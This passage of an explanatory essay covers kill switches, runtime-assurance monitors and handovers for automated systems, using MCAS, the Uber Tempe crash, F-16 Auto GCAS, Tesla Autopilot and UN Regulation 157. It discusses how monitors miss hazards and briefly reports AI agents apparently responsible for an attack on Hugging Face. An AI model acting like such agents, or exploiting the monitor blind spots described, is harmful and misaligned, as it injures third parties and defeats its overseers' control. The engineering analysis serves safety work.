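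The second was to use the thumb switches, which stopped MCAS immediately and could reverse what it had done. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot finished trimming, MCAS started again. In the terms used earlier, the switches were an override, not a disengagement. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would use them to return the aircraft fully to trim, but the crew of flight 302 did not.

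### What the stabilizer cutout switches removed

The remaining control was a pair of cutout switches next to the flap lever. Moving either one cut power to the trim motor, so MCAS, the autopilot and the pilots' thumb switches could no longer move the stabilizer. *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, an encyclopedia article and so a weaker source than the accident report, says that on earlier 737s at least one of the two switches left some electric trim working. A switch that cut only the automatic commands would have let the pilots keep using their thumb switches.

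The positions below come from EAIB. The scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17, and about 4 is neutral.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 units |
| 05:40:09 | First MCAS command ends after 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew probably moves the switches to cutout, after trimming against a second MCAS command | 2.3 |
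| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command | 2.3, no movement |
| 05:43:11 | Power to the motor is back on | 2.3 |
| About 05:43:26 | Fourth MCAS command ends | 1.0 |

The third command shows that the switches worked. MCAS was still issuing commands, but the motor had no power. The stabilizer, however, was now stuck well below its position when the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to hold the nose up with the elevator. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kg) for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and dropped when only one did.

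With the motor off, the pilots could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel connected to it by cables, at about 15 turns per unit. Returning it from 2.3 units to 4.6 would have taken about 35 turns. MCAS had moved it slightly further in nine seconds. The effort needed to turn the wheel also varies with flight conditions, and the engines stayed near takeoff thrust while the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand at about 05:41:50 and reported that it was not working.

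At 05:43:04 the captain said that pulling together was not enough, and the crew restored power to the motor. They made two short nose-up trim inputs. They also tried to engage the autopilot, which would have suspended MCAS, but the autopilot engages only when the force on the column is below 5 pounds. About five seconds after the last trim input, MCAS activated for the fourth time. The recordings stopped 23 seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

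Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the Ethiopian report had not examined them enough. It argued that enough nose-up trimming with the thumb switches would have kept the column forces controllable for the whole flight, including while the electric trim was cut off (AINonline, 2022). AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* summarises similar comments from the French investigators, who added that the captain had not reduced thrust, and that excessive speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on the column and the trim wheel unmanageable. The NTSB said it published its comments itself because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

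These objections don't show that the design was sound. If the board is right, the crew had to trim before cutting the power, while a stall warning shook the captain's column and the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed. Operators had received information on MCAS four months earlier, after the Lion Air crash, but Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required only instructions for pilots, not formal training. The cutout switches also didn't give the predictable result that ISO expects of a machine's emergency stop, because the outcome depended on where the stabilizer was when the pilots used them.

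### The changes to the 737 MAX

The two MCAS crashes killed 346 people. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) lists new software that limits MCAS and a new alert that tells pilots when an angle-of-attack sensor is faulty. An earlier alert for disagreeing sensors was meant for every MAX, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that Ethiopian Airlines had not bought. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* says that one of the four required design changes should ensure that crews can recognise and respond to erroneous stabilizer movement. Airlines also had to test the sensors and make a readiness flight with each aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* reports that pilots had to complete simulator training on MCAS failures.

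Boeing also had to reroute the stabilizer trim wires, partly because a short circuit might have moved the stabilizer much as MCAS had. Better software would not prevent this, because the current would reach the motor without passing through the software. Separating the wires makes a short circuit less likely, and the cutout switches can still cut the motor's power.

### Tempe: turning on the AI turned off a protection

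A crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved the opposite fault. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms that engaging the software automatically deactivated Volvo's forward collision warning and emergency braking. Both were active during manual driving, and the airbags and seat belt tensioners were active in either mode.

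Volvo and ATG gave two reasons for this arrangement. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The systems also shared a brake module, which Volvo had not designed to prioritize one command over the other if its own emergency system and ATG's software both ordered braking. ATG avoided the conflict by disabling Volvo's system, which was a finished protective system.

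ATG's software also had its own output gate, called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it held back the braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. ATG added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it then calculated that even its maximum permitted braking, 7 m/s², could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

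The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, and suppression lasted until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her mobile phone as the probable cause of the crash.

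A rough calculation suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little, because a second restriction on the same output kept the brakes from building up force in time. The car covered about 22 m in those last 1.2 seconds. ATG's software let deceleration grow by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so even if the car had begun braking at once, with no delay in the brakes themselves, it would still have struck her at about 35 mph. At 20 m/s² per second, the limit that ATG adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

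Volvo's disabled system might have done better. In a simulation by Volvo, automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. A closed-course reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the general result. The same model of car either avoided a moving dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

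When ATG resumed road tests in December 2018, Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while the experimental software drove. To run both systems together, ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for when each system's braking commands take priority. The two companies solved these technical problems within nine months. ATG had also removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, although it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

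### What must survive the cut and what must return

Designers can prevent faults like these by listing every function that shares a sensor, computer, actuator or power supply with the AI component. They need to know each function's state while the component is on, at the moment of the cut, and afterwards.

The switch must leave running the functions that protect people whether a person or the AI is driving, and those that the fallback needs. In a car, the first group includes airbags and emergency braking, and the second includes powered brakes, steering and the sensors they depend on. On the 737 MAX, electric trim belonged to the second group, but the cutout switches disabled it. If such a function shares an actuator with the AI component, the switch should block the component's commands before they combine with other commands to that actuator. A second switch can cut the actuator's power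 if the first one fails, provided people can still move the part it controls by other means at the speeds and loads they may face.

Some functions have to be off while the AI component is on, perhaps because the two would send conflicting commands. These functions must turn back on automatically when the component goes off. They should do so however the component stops, even if a software crash prevents it from signaling that it has stopped. Engineers also need to measure how long this takes. If an emergency braking system needs two seconds to restart its sensors and detect the objects around the car, then at 20 m/s the car travels 40 m without that protection, just after a person has taken over in what may already be an emergency.

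MCAS started working once the autopilot was off. Designers should therefore also check whether the cut would activate any dormant function that relies on the data that made the cut necessary. If it would, the switch should keep that function off too, or the function should compare its data with an independent source before it acts.

When several components can command the same actuator, the system also needs a rule for which one takes priority. No fixed order suits every case. Applying the strongest braking command is a reasonable starting point for a car about to hit a pedestrian, but it would also let a faulty emergency system stop the car on a motorway for no reason. For the person taking over, the most important requirement is that the rule never gives a component that has just been switched off priority over the driver.

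## What triggers the switch

The trigger for a kill switch can be a person who presses a button, a monitor that detects a dangerous state, or a timer that runs out when a regular signal stops. A person may notice a fault that no sensor measures but react too slowly. A timer reacts within a fraction of a second, but only to a missing signal. A system that can do serious harm usually needs more than one of these triggers.

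### A person

People can respond to things nobody thought to measure, such as a burning smell or a call from a customer confused by an agent's email. They can also recognise that an action is wrong even when it breaks no set limit. Their main weakness is that they take time to react, which is why the FAA builds delays into its autopilot tests. When a collision-avoidance display tells a pilot to climb or turn, the pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, according to NASA (2023). In that time, two aircraft flying head-on, each at 100 m/s, get 1,000 m closer.

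SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management, found that pilots often don't respond to these instructions exactly as the system's designers assumed, which reduces its safety benefit. Airbus has therefore linked the system to the autopilot on some aircraft, so that the aircraft responds by itself.

A person overseeing a software agent may see no sign that it is causing harm. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that terminates an agent, stops it from restarting and cuts its network access. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Security staff first have to detect the harm and work out which agent is causing it, which can take far longer than the shutdown. The AI company Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, and a week passed after the attack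 ended before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

### A monitor with a backup

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit and stops the component once the measurement crosses it. For a moving vehicle, that is often too late. Runtime assurance stops the component earlier, while a backup can still rescue the system.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this history in *ASTM F3269* and quote Sha's description of it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Engineers may be unable to prove that a complex controller is safe, but they can often prove it for a much simpler one. They can then let the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still take over successfully. This suits learned components well because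 testing before deployment can't rule out behaviour their designers didn't anticipate, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, turns the idea into a standard, mainly for drones. It works as follows:

1. The complex controller sends its commands to the aircraft through a switch. It can be a learned model or any other function that its makers can't certify in the usual way.
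2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It looks for impossible values, late messages and readings that contradict each other or the known physics of the aircraft.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the controller's commands or both with a trigger threshold.
4. If they cross the threshold, the monitor orders the switch to take its commands from a recovery function, a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance.
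5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within its hard limits and, where possible, brings it back inside the threshold. The monitor may then return control to the complex controller.

The threshold lies inside the hard limits to leave room for recovery. A flight can go four ways. The complex controller may never cross the threshold. It may cross the threshold and regain control after the recovery function returns the aircraft to the normal region. The recovery function may be unable to return the aircraft to that region but still keep it within the hard limits. Or the aircraft may cross a hard limit, which is the only outcome in which the runtime assurance has failed.

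Unlike a machine's emergency stop, step 5 requires no manual reset. An automatic return makes sense after a gust of wind, but after a controller fault it may repeat the danger. ASTM warns designers to prevent "chattering", or frequent switching back and forth. It seems wiser for a monitor that works as a kill switch to keep the component off after a serious intervention until a person has investigated the cause.

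Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex controller performs a task that calls for the highest level of design assurance, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need that level too. ASTM says designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

### How early the monitor has to act

The formula for the stopping distance of a car also gives the height at which a monitor must interrupt a descent. Suppose that an aircraft is sinking at 20 m/s and that detection, switching and the start of the recovery take one second in total. Suppose also that the recovery is a 2 g pull-up. One g only balances the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 10 m/s² to stop the descent. The height it loses is

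*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 40 m.

With a 5 g pull-up, *a* is about 40 m/s² and the loss falls to 25 m. A stronger recovery therefore lets the monitor wait longer and interrupt fewer descents that the pilot would have ended safely.

For complicated motion, the monitor can compute the recovery ahead of time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over now. Let *x* be the current state of the aircraft and φ(θ, *x*) its predicted state after θ seconds under the backup. The function *h* measures the margin to the nearest limit, and *h*_b is positive or zero in a smaller region where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The monitor calculates

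*H*(*x*) = min { *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), min *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for θ from 0 to *T* }.

If *H* is zero or more, the whole predicted path stays within the limits and reaches the safe region within *T* seconds, so recovery is still possible. As *H* falls toward zero, less time remains for a successful takeover.

Their system then blends the two sets of commands. A parameter λ rises from 0, where the pilot's commands pass unchanged, to 1, where the backup replaces them. In five flights on a modified F-16, the system kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights tested the monitor against a human pilot, not a learned controller, which might fail in ways no pilot would think of. Blending makes the takeover less abrupt, but a kill switch has to raise λ all the way to 1, because a faulty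 component still has some influence at any lower value.

Even with perfect predictions, a monitor protects only against hazards that someone has turned into a limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing driving monitors mostly check for collisions and whether the car stays on the drivable surface. They don't check whether a command will leave the car unable to reach its checkpoints or stay out of a restricted area. A monitor can also miss false sensor data, as happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

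### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force fighters. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. High acceleration can make a pilot lose consciousness, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in 2020 in which the pilot lost consciousness and the software recovered the jet.

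The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it. In ASTM's terms, the complex function here is the pilot, who is licensed but can become disoriented or faint. The same architecture can let a simple program overrule an AI model.

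FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, documentation for an open-source version, ranks the design rules:

1. Do no harm. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it turns itself off, because it might otherwise pull toward the ground.
2. Do not interfere. It acts only when a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Putting the system's purpose last makes sense when the pilot is competent, because if the system does nothing, someone who is nearly always right stays in control. But when a monitor supervises an unproven AI component, doing nothing leaves that component running. If the monitor's own sensors fail, it may be safer for it to turn off the AI, provided the backup doesn't need the same sensors.

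Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably at an earlier date. Both organisations helped develop the system, and counting a "save" requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious. The FAA VAIL Project also states that the F-16 had no such accident in the more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, whose team included people who had tested the military version, claim only a significant reduction in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (2024). Counts of saves also leave out unnecessary interventions.

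### Tests on learned controllers

Engineers have begun to put similar monitors around controllers that learn by trial and error. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes one for a drone model called Quadrotor3D. Training penalised the controller whenever the override had to step in. Afterwards the override never intervened, even when the researchers changed the drone's mass by up to 30% or disturbed its thrust in several ways. They say this result applies to the conditions they tested and is not a formal guarantee.

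The thrust result is weaker evidence than it appears because the override monitors the drone's tilt, while thrust disturbances mainly affect its height and would be unlikely to trigger it in any case. When a monitor does not trigger, the controller may be good, or the monitor may be measuring the wrong variable. To find out which, testers have to cause the failure that the monitor is meant to detect.

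In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) take a learned satellite-pointing controller from simulation to tests in orbit. They combine a "watchdog", which uses the neural network's internal activity to predict when its performance will decline, with separate guardrails that enforce hard limits. They ran the controller with real flight hardware on the ground, but those tests did not yet include faulty sensors or actuators, the conditions in which the monitors would matter most.

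A controller can also learn when to shift control to a safety policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a system in which the safety policy gains influence as the system nears its limits. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, the safety policy intervenes mainly once the safety margin drops below about 0.3. The experiments included a real cart and pole. This early, gradual response may avoid abrupt takeovers, but the part that decides how strongly to intervene is itself learned, so it can't replace a simple monitor that engineers have verified.

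### A timer that waits for a heartbeat

A frozen program can't report that it has frozen, so designers make it send a heartbeat, a short signal at regular intervals, while it is running. Each heartbeat restarts a timer in a separate circuit or computer. If the heartbeats stop, the timer runs out and triggers the switch.

Suppose driving software sends ten heartbeats a second and the timer runs out 0.3 seconds after the last one. If the software freezes, the switch acts 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later, depending on when the next heartbeat was due. At 30 m/s the car travels 6 to 9 m in that time.

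A shorter limit would trigger the switch sooner but would cause more needless shutdowns. If one heartbeat in 1,000 is lost at random and there are 36,000 heartbeats an hour, a timer that trips after a single loss would stop the car about 36 times an hour. Requiring two losses in a row would reduce that to about once in 28 hours, and requiring three, to about once in 28,000 hours. Real losses often come in bursts, for instance when a processor is overloaded, so the true figures would be worse.

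The timer's main weakness is that it doesn't check whether the component's decisions are good. Software that is steering toward a wall can still send every heartbeat on time. Even a frozen planner can appear healthy if a separate part of the program sends the heartbeat. Designers should therefore let the component send a heartbeat only after it has read new sensor data and finished a round of planning.

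The monitor needs a timer as well, because a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures in the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Over a network, a heartbeat can be a lease, a permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it.

### Why most shutdowns can be mistakes

Serious hazards are rare, so even an accurate monitor may be wrong most of the time it acts. Suppose that a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours, that the monitor detects 99% of them, and that it raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours it causes 0.99 justified shutdowns on average and 10 nuisance trips, which are shutdowns when no hazard was present. The justified share is

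0.99/(0.99 + 10) = 9%.

Reducing false alarms raises the share much more than improving detection does. Even a monitor that caught every hazard would raise it only to 9.1%. The figures below are for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 10 hours a day and together meet about one real hazard daily.

| False alarms | Justified share of shutdowns | Nuisance trips in the fleet per day |
|---|---|---|
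| 1 per 100 hours | 1% | 100 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 9% | 10 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 91% | 0.1 |

At 9%, the monitor still does more good than harm if a justified shutdown prevents more than about ten times the damage that a nuisance trip causes (10/0.99). A ground-collision avoidance system easily meets this condition, because an unnecessary climb lasting a few seconds is trivial compared with a crash. A system that stops a car in a motorway lane may not, because a needless stop can kill someone.

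This calculation assumes that operators leave the monitor on. That assumption would be doubtful for the NASA light-aircraft software that Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In simulation, the system prevented a collision in 98.45% of 49,804 activations. The researchers then replayed 3,377 hours of real flights, none of which had ended in a collision. The system would have activated 6,757 times, or twice an hour, with at least one activation on about a third of the flights. The recordings didn't include wind or the aircraft's attitude, so some activations may be artefacts of the reconstruction. Even so, few pilots would put up with a system that took the controls at anything near that rate.

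LeClair and colleagues report few needless activations in flight tests with a version of the same NASA software, but the tests lasted only 61.3 hours. At the usual 95% confidence, even a test of that length with no false alarms couldn't rule out a rate of about one in 20 hours. The team also observes that pilots often ignore or disable collision-avoidance systems that interfere too much.

A less sensitive monitor can give more protection if fewer operators turn it off. A monitor that detects 99% of hazards protects against only 49.5% of them if half the operators turn it off, while one that detects 90% protects against all of that 90% if everyone leaves it on. Hook and colleagues therefore suggest that their system might give up some protection in return for fewer interventions.

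Designers can often reduce false alarms with smaller drawbacks. A second sensor can confirm the danger, although it won't help if both sensors share the same fault. The backup and the complex controller can also share information so that the backup triggers fewer unnecessary takeovers, an approach that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) traces to an earlier design called Neural Simplex. Simply waiting for confirmation, as Uber's test car did in Tempe, is riskier because it uses up time needed for recovery.

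### Keeping the component off in the first place

The built-in guard in CSIRO's pattern requires someone to decide in which conditions the AI component may run, and ASTM offers a good way to do so. Each condition in which the aircraft may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If *M* is the set of conditions the monitors cover and *R* the set the recovery functions cover, the permitted set is their overlap, *M* ∩ *R*. Where either is missing, designers can add it or forbid operation.

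The guard should keep the system where its recovery function is safe to use, not only where the AI performs well. A drone's learned controller might fly perfectly over a city, but if the drone's only recovery function is to land straight down, the guard should keep the drone away from crowded streets.

The guard must keep checking conditions after the start, because they change. If a car is approved only for motorways and its driver needs ten seconds to take over, at 30 m/s the guard must act at least 300 m before the motorway ends. Some conditions are also hard to recognise. A map shows where the motorway ends, but no single sensor can detect whether a scene is unlike anything in the model's training data.

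Guards on the protective system need more care. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants automatic avoidance of other aircraft to stay off below 1,500 feet, to prevent nuisance activations during takeoff and landing. Hook and colleagues tried a narrower guard that suppressed ground-collision activations over runways. In one month of flight data, it reduced activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Such a guard also removes protection, so it should cover as little as possible. An aircraft whose speed, bank or pitch is outside the autopilot's normal range may be the one that most needs help, and LeClair and colleagues recommend that a ground-collision system still activate in that state, even if it is then less likely to succeed.

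### Stopping without permission

The person who first sees the harm is often a machine operator, a nurse or a customer service worker rather than the manager responsible for the system. If that person needs approval to stop the component, the harm continues while they wait. For example, if an agent sends ten wrong payments a minute and approval takes three minutes, it sends another 30 wrong payments before anyone can use the switch.

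Front-line staff don't need to be certain of a hazard before they stop the component. Let *p* be the probability that a worried employee is right. If a missed hazard does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 5%. An employee who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence, so the right to stop the component is of little use unless managers also accept honest mistakes.

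Staff may stop the component too often, or use the switch to avoid work they dislike. Managers can record each stop and review the pattern later, which is much less burdensome than requiring approval in advance. They can also make restarting harder than stopping, by letting only someone who has checked what went wrong restart the component.

A more serious limit is the need for a safe fallback. Anyone on a factory floor can safely stop a conveyor belt, but a passenger who could disconnect an airliner's autopilot would endanger everyone on board. Staff can be free to use the switch only where the system stops safely by itself or a competent person is ready to take over. Elsewhere, they still need a way to immediately alert someone who can stop the component and control what happens next.

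## What takes over when a car's driving system is switched off

If a car's driver must watch the road while the software is on, that driver takes over when it goes off. A car with nobody at the wheel has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Engineers usually sort driving systems by the levels of SAE International, a standards body. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2022), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, defines a Level 2 system as one that can steer and also brake or accelerate while the driver stays "fully and continuously engaged". A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, also puts those systems at Level 2. Some systems between Level 2 and driverless taxis do the driving on motorways and let the driver look away, but they may ask the driver to take over and must stop the car if nobody does.

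### Sixteen Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which sets its speed. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 such crashes, including some with road maintenance trucks. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one. In most of the crashes, a forward collision warning came on immediately before the impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot aborted control of the car less than one second before the first impact.

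In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 30 m/s, a car covers 240 m in that time, twice the 120 m stopping distance in the first section's worked example. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Most of these drivers were supervising properly by the standard of Tesla's software. The cars' sensors detected that all 11 had their hands on the wheel, and nine received either no reminder to pay attention or none until the last minute before the crash.

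It is easy to measure whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, but that is a poor guide to where the driver is looking or what they are thinking about. NHTSA found the same thing in a wider set of crashes. In 37 of the 43 with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

### Why the late shutoff does not prove intent

The one-second figure has attracted the most attention. Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot "gave up control" of the cars, and a reader could easily suspect that Tesla had programmed it to do so so the company could claim the system was off when the car crashed.

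NHTSA's document doesn't support that conclusion. It gives no reason for the shutoffs, and several innocent ones are possible. A driver who looks up late and brakes or turns the wheel sharply will disengage the system. The software may also have reached a situation it couldn't handle, or emergency braking may have taken priority. The warnings just before impact show that some system in most of these cars had detected the danger by then, so a change of control at the same moment is not surprising. An average over 16 crashes also doesn't show how much the individual times varied.

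Switching Autopilot off just before a crash wouldn't have kept the crash out of NHTSA's investigation either, because the agency's data request to Tesla counted every crash in which the system had been engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. That doesn't rule out a motive, since a company might care more about publicity or lawsuits than about the regulator's count. Settling the question would require knowing which conditions in the code end Autopilot's control and why the engineers chose them.

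The timing of the shutoff matters more for safety than the motive. A driver who has missed a parked fire engine for seven seconds won't avoid it in the last second. Most of these crashes would probably have happened even if Autopilot had stayed on until the impact. The shutoff came too late to count as a handover to the driver, and emergency braking was the only fallback that could still help.

### What drivers did in a larger set of crashes

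NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) extends the analysis to 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, Autopilot was unrelated to the crash, or there was too little information. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

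For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. A car moving at 30 m/s covers 150 m in five seconds, so under the same assumptions as before, an attentive driver could have stopped for a stationary obstacle in more than half of these crashes. With two seconds' notice, or 60 m, the same driver would travel 45 m before braking began and would still hit the obstacle at about 27 m/s, unless steering helped.

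NHTSA also looked at what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

The data cover only crashes and leave out every case in which a driver took over in time, so they can't show how often a handover fails. NHTSA warns that even the number of crashes is uncertain, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. The analysis does establish that a common type of failure began well before the last second, with a driver who was not ready to take over. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with software that would run almost anywhere.

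In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot and conceded that the system's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. NHTSA's figures are from before the recall, so they can't show whether the fix worked.

### Steering off, speed control on

In another 111 crashes in the same analysis, the driver seems to have accidentally turned off Autosteer by pushing the wheel hard enough to exceed the override threshold. Cruise control stayed on, so the car continued at its set speed with nobody steering, then left its lane or the road. NHTSA examined 55 of these cases in detail, and in 43 of them the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

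A car travelling at 30 m/s and pointed one degree away from its lane's direction drifts about 2.6 m sideways in five seconds, so a slight nudge is enough to send it off course. A driver who knows the steering is off can easily correct the drift. These drivers probably thought the steering was still on, because the car kept its speed and felt much as it had a moment earlier.

Autopilot's design made the mistake more likely. It resisted a driver who tried to adjust the steering by hand, then turned Autosteer off, leaving the other half of the system on. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, suspending lane centring in the meantime and resuming it afterwards. Designers can avoid this problem by turning both functions off together, with a clear warning, or by copying the competitors.

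### How fast people respond

Research on ordinary driving gives a lower limit for how long a takeover takes. Cruise (2024), the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, released an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that summarises some of this research. Most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to hazards they expect. They need about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 to 90 m.

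All of these people were already driving. Someone taking over from software may also have to look up, work out what the car is doing and take hold of the wheel, so a realistic takeover takes longer than any of these times. Even the shortest of them is longer than the average notice that Autopilot's shutoff gave the Tesla drivers. Level 2 systems rely on the assumption that drivers are always supervising and so need no notice, but the crash data show that this assumption can fail badly.

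### Ten seconds to answer: UN Regulation 157

A system that lets the driver stop watching has to give proper notice before handing back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, which are in primary control of the car while active. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally capped these systems at 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

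When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must do so immediately if it detects a failure or an unplanned event such as roadworks. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The table is for a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) that keeps its speed during the request and then brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking the regulation normally lets the system aim for.

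| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Light, with a sound or vibration; films and other entertainment on the car's screens stop; the system keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The request becomes more insistent and includes a vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
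| About 19 s | The car is at a standstill | 524 m |

The last figure comes from 36.1 × 10 + 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 361 + 163 m. This distance is well above the 300 m in the previous section's example, mainly because it also allows for a driver who never takes over.

The car must also monitor whether the driver is able to respond. It issues the request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and at most 15 seconds later it issues the request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for about 30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds, and more than 2 km, before the car stops. This delay is acceptable as long as the software is working, because it keeps driving throughout, but it would be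 a very poor response to a fault in the software itself.

For severe faults, the regulation lets the system skip the wait and begin the manoeuvre immediately. It also states that the system may then no longer meet the regulation's requirements. The first section raised this problem with category 1 stops: the controller meant to stop the car may be the one that has failed. Under the regulation, manufacturers declare their strategy for such a case and a testing body judges it.

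### When the driver wants the system off

Regulation 157 recognizes that switching the system off can be dangerous. The off control must resist accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off. A machine's emergency stop needs only a single press. The added conditions make sense at speed, when somebody has to steer as soon as the system is off, but they also make the control less suitable for a passenger to use if the driver is slumped over the wheel.

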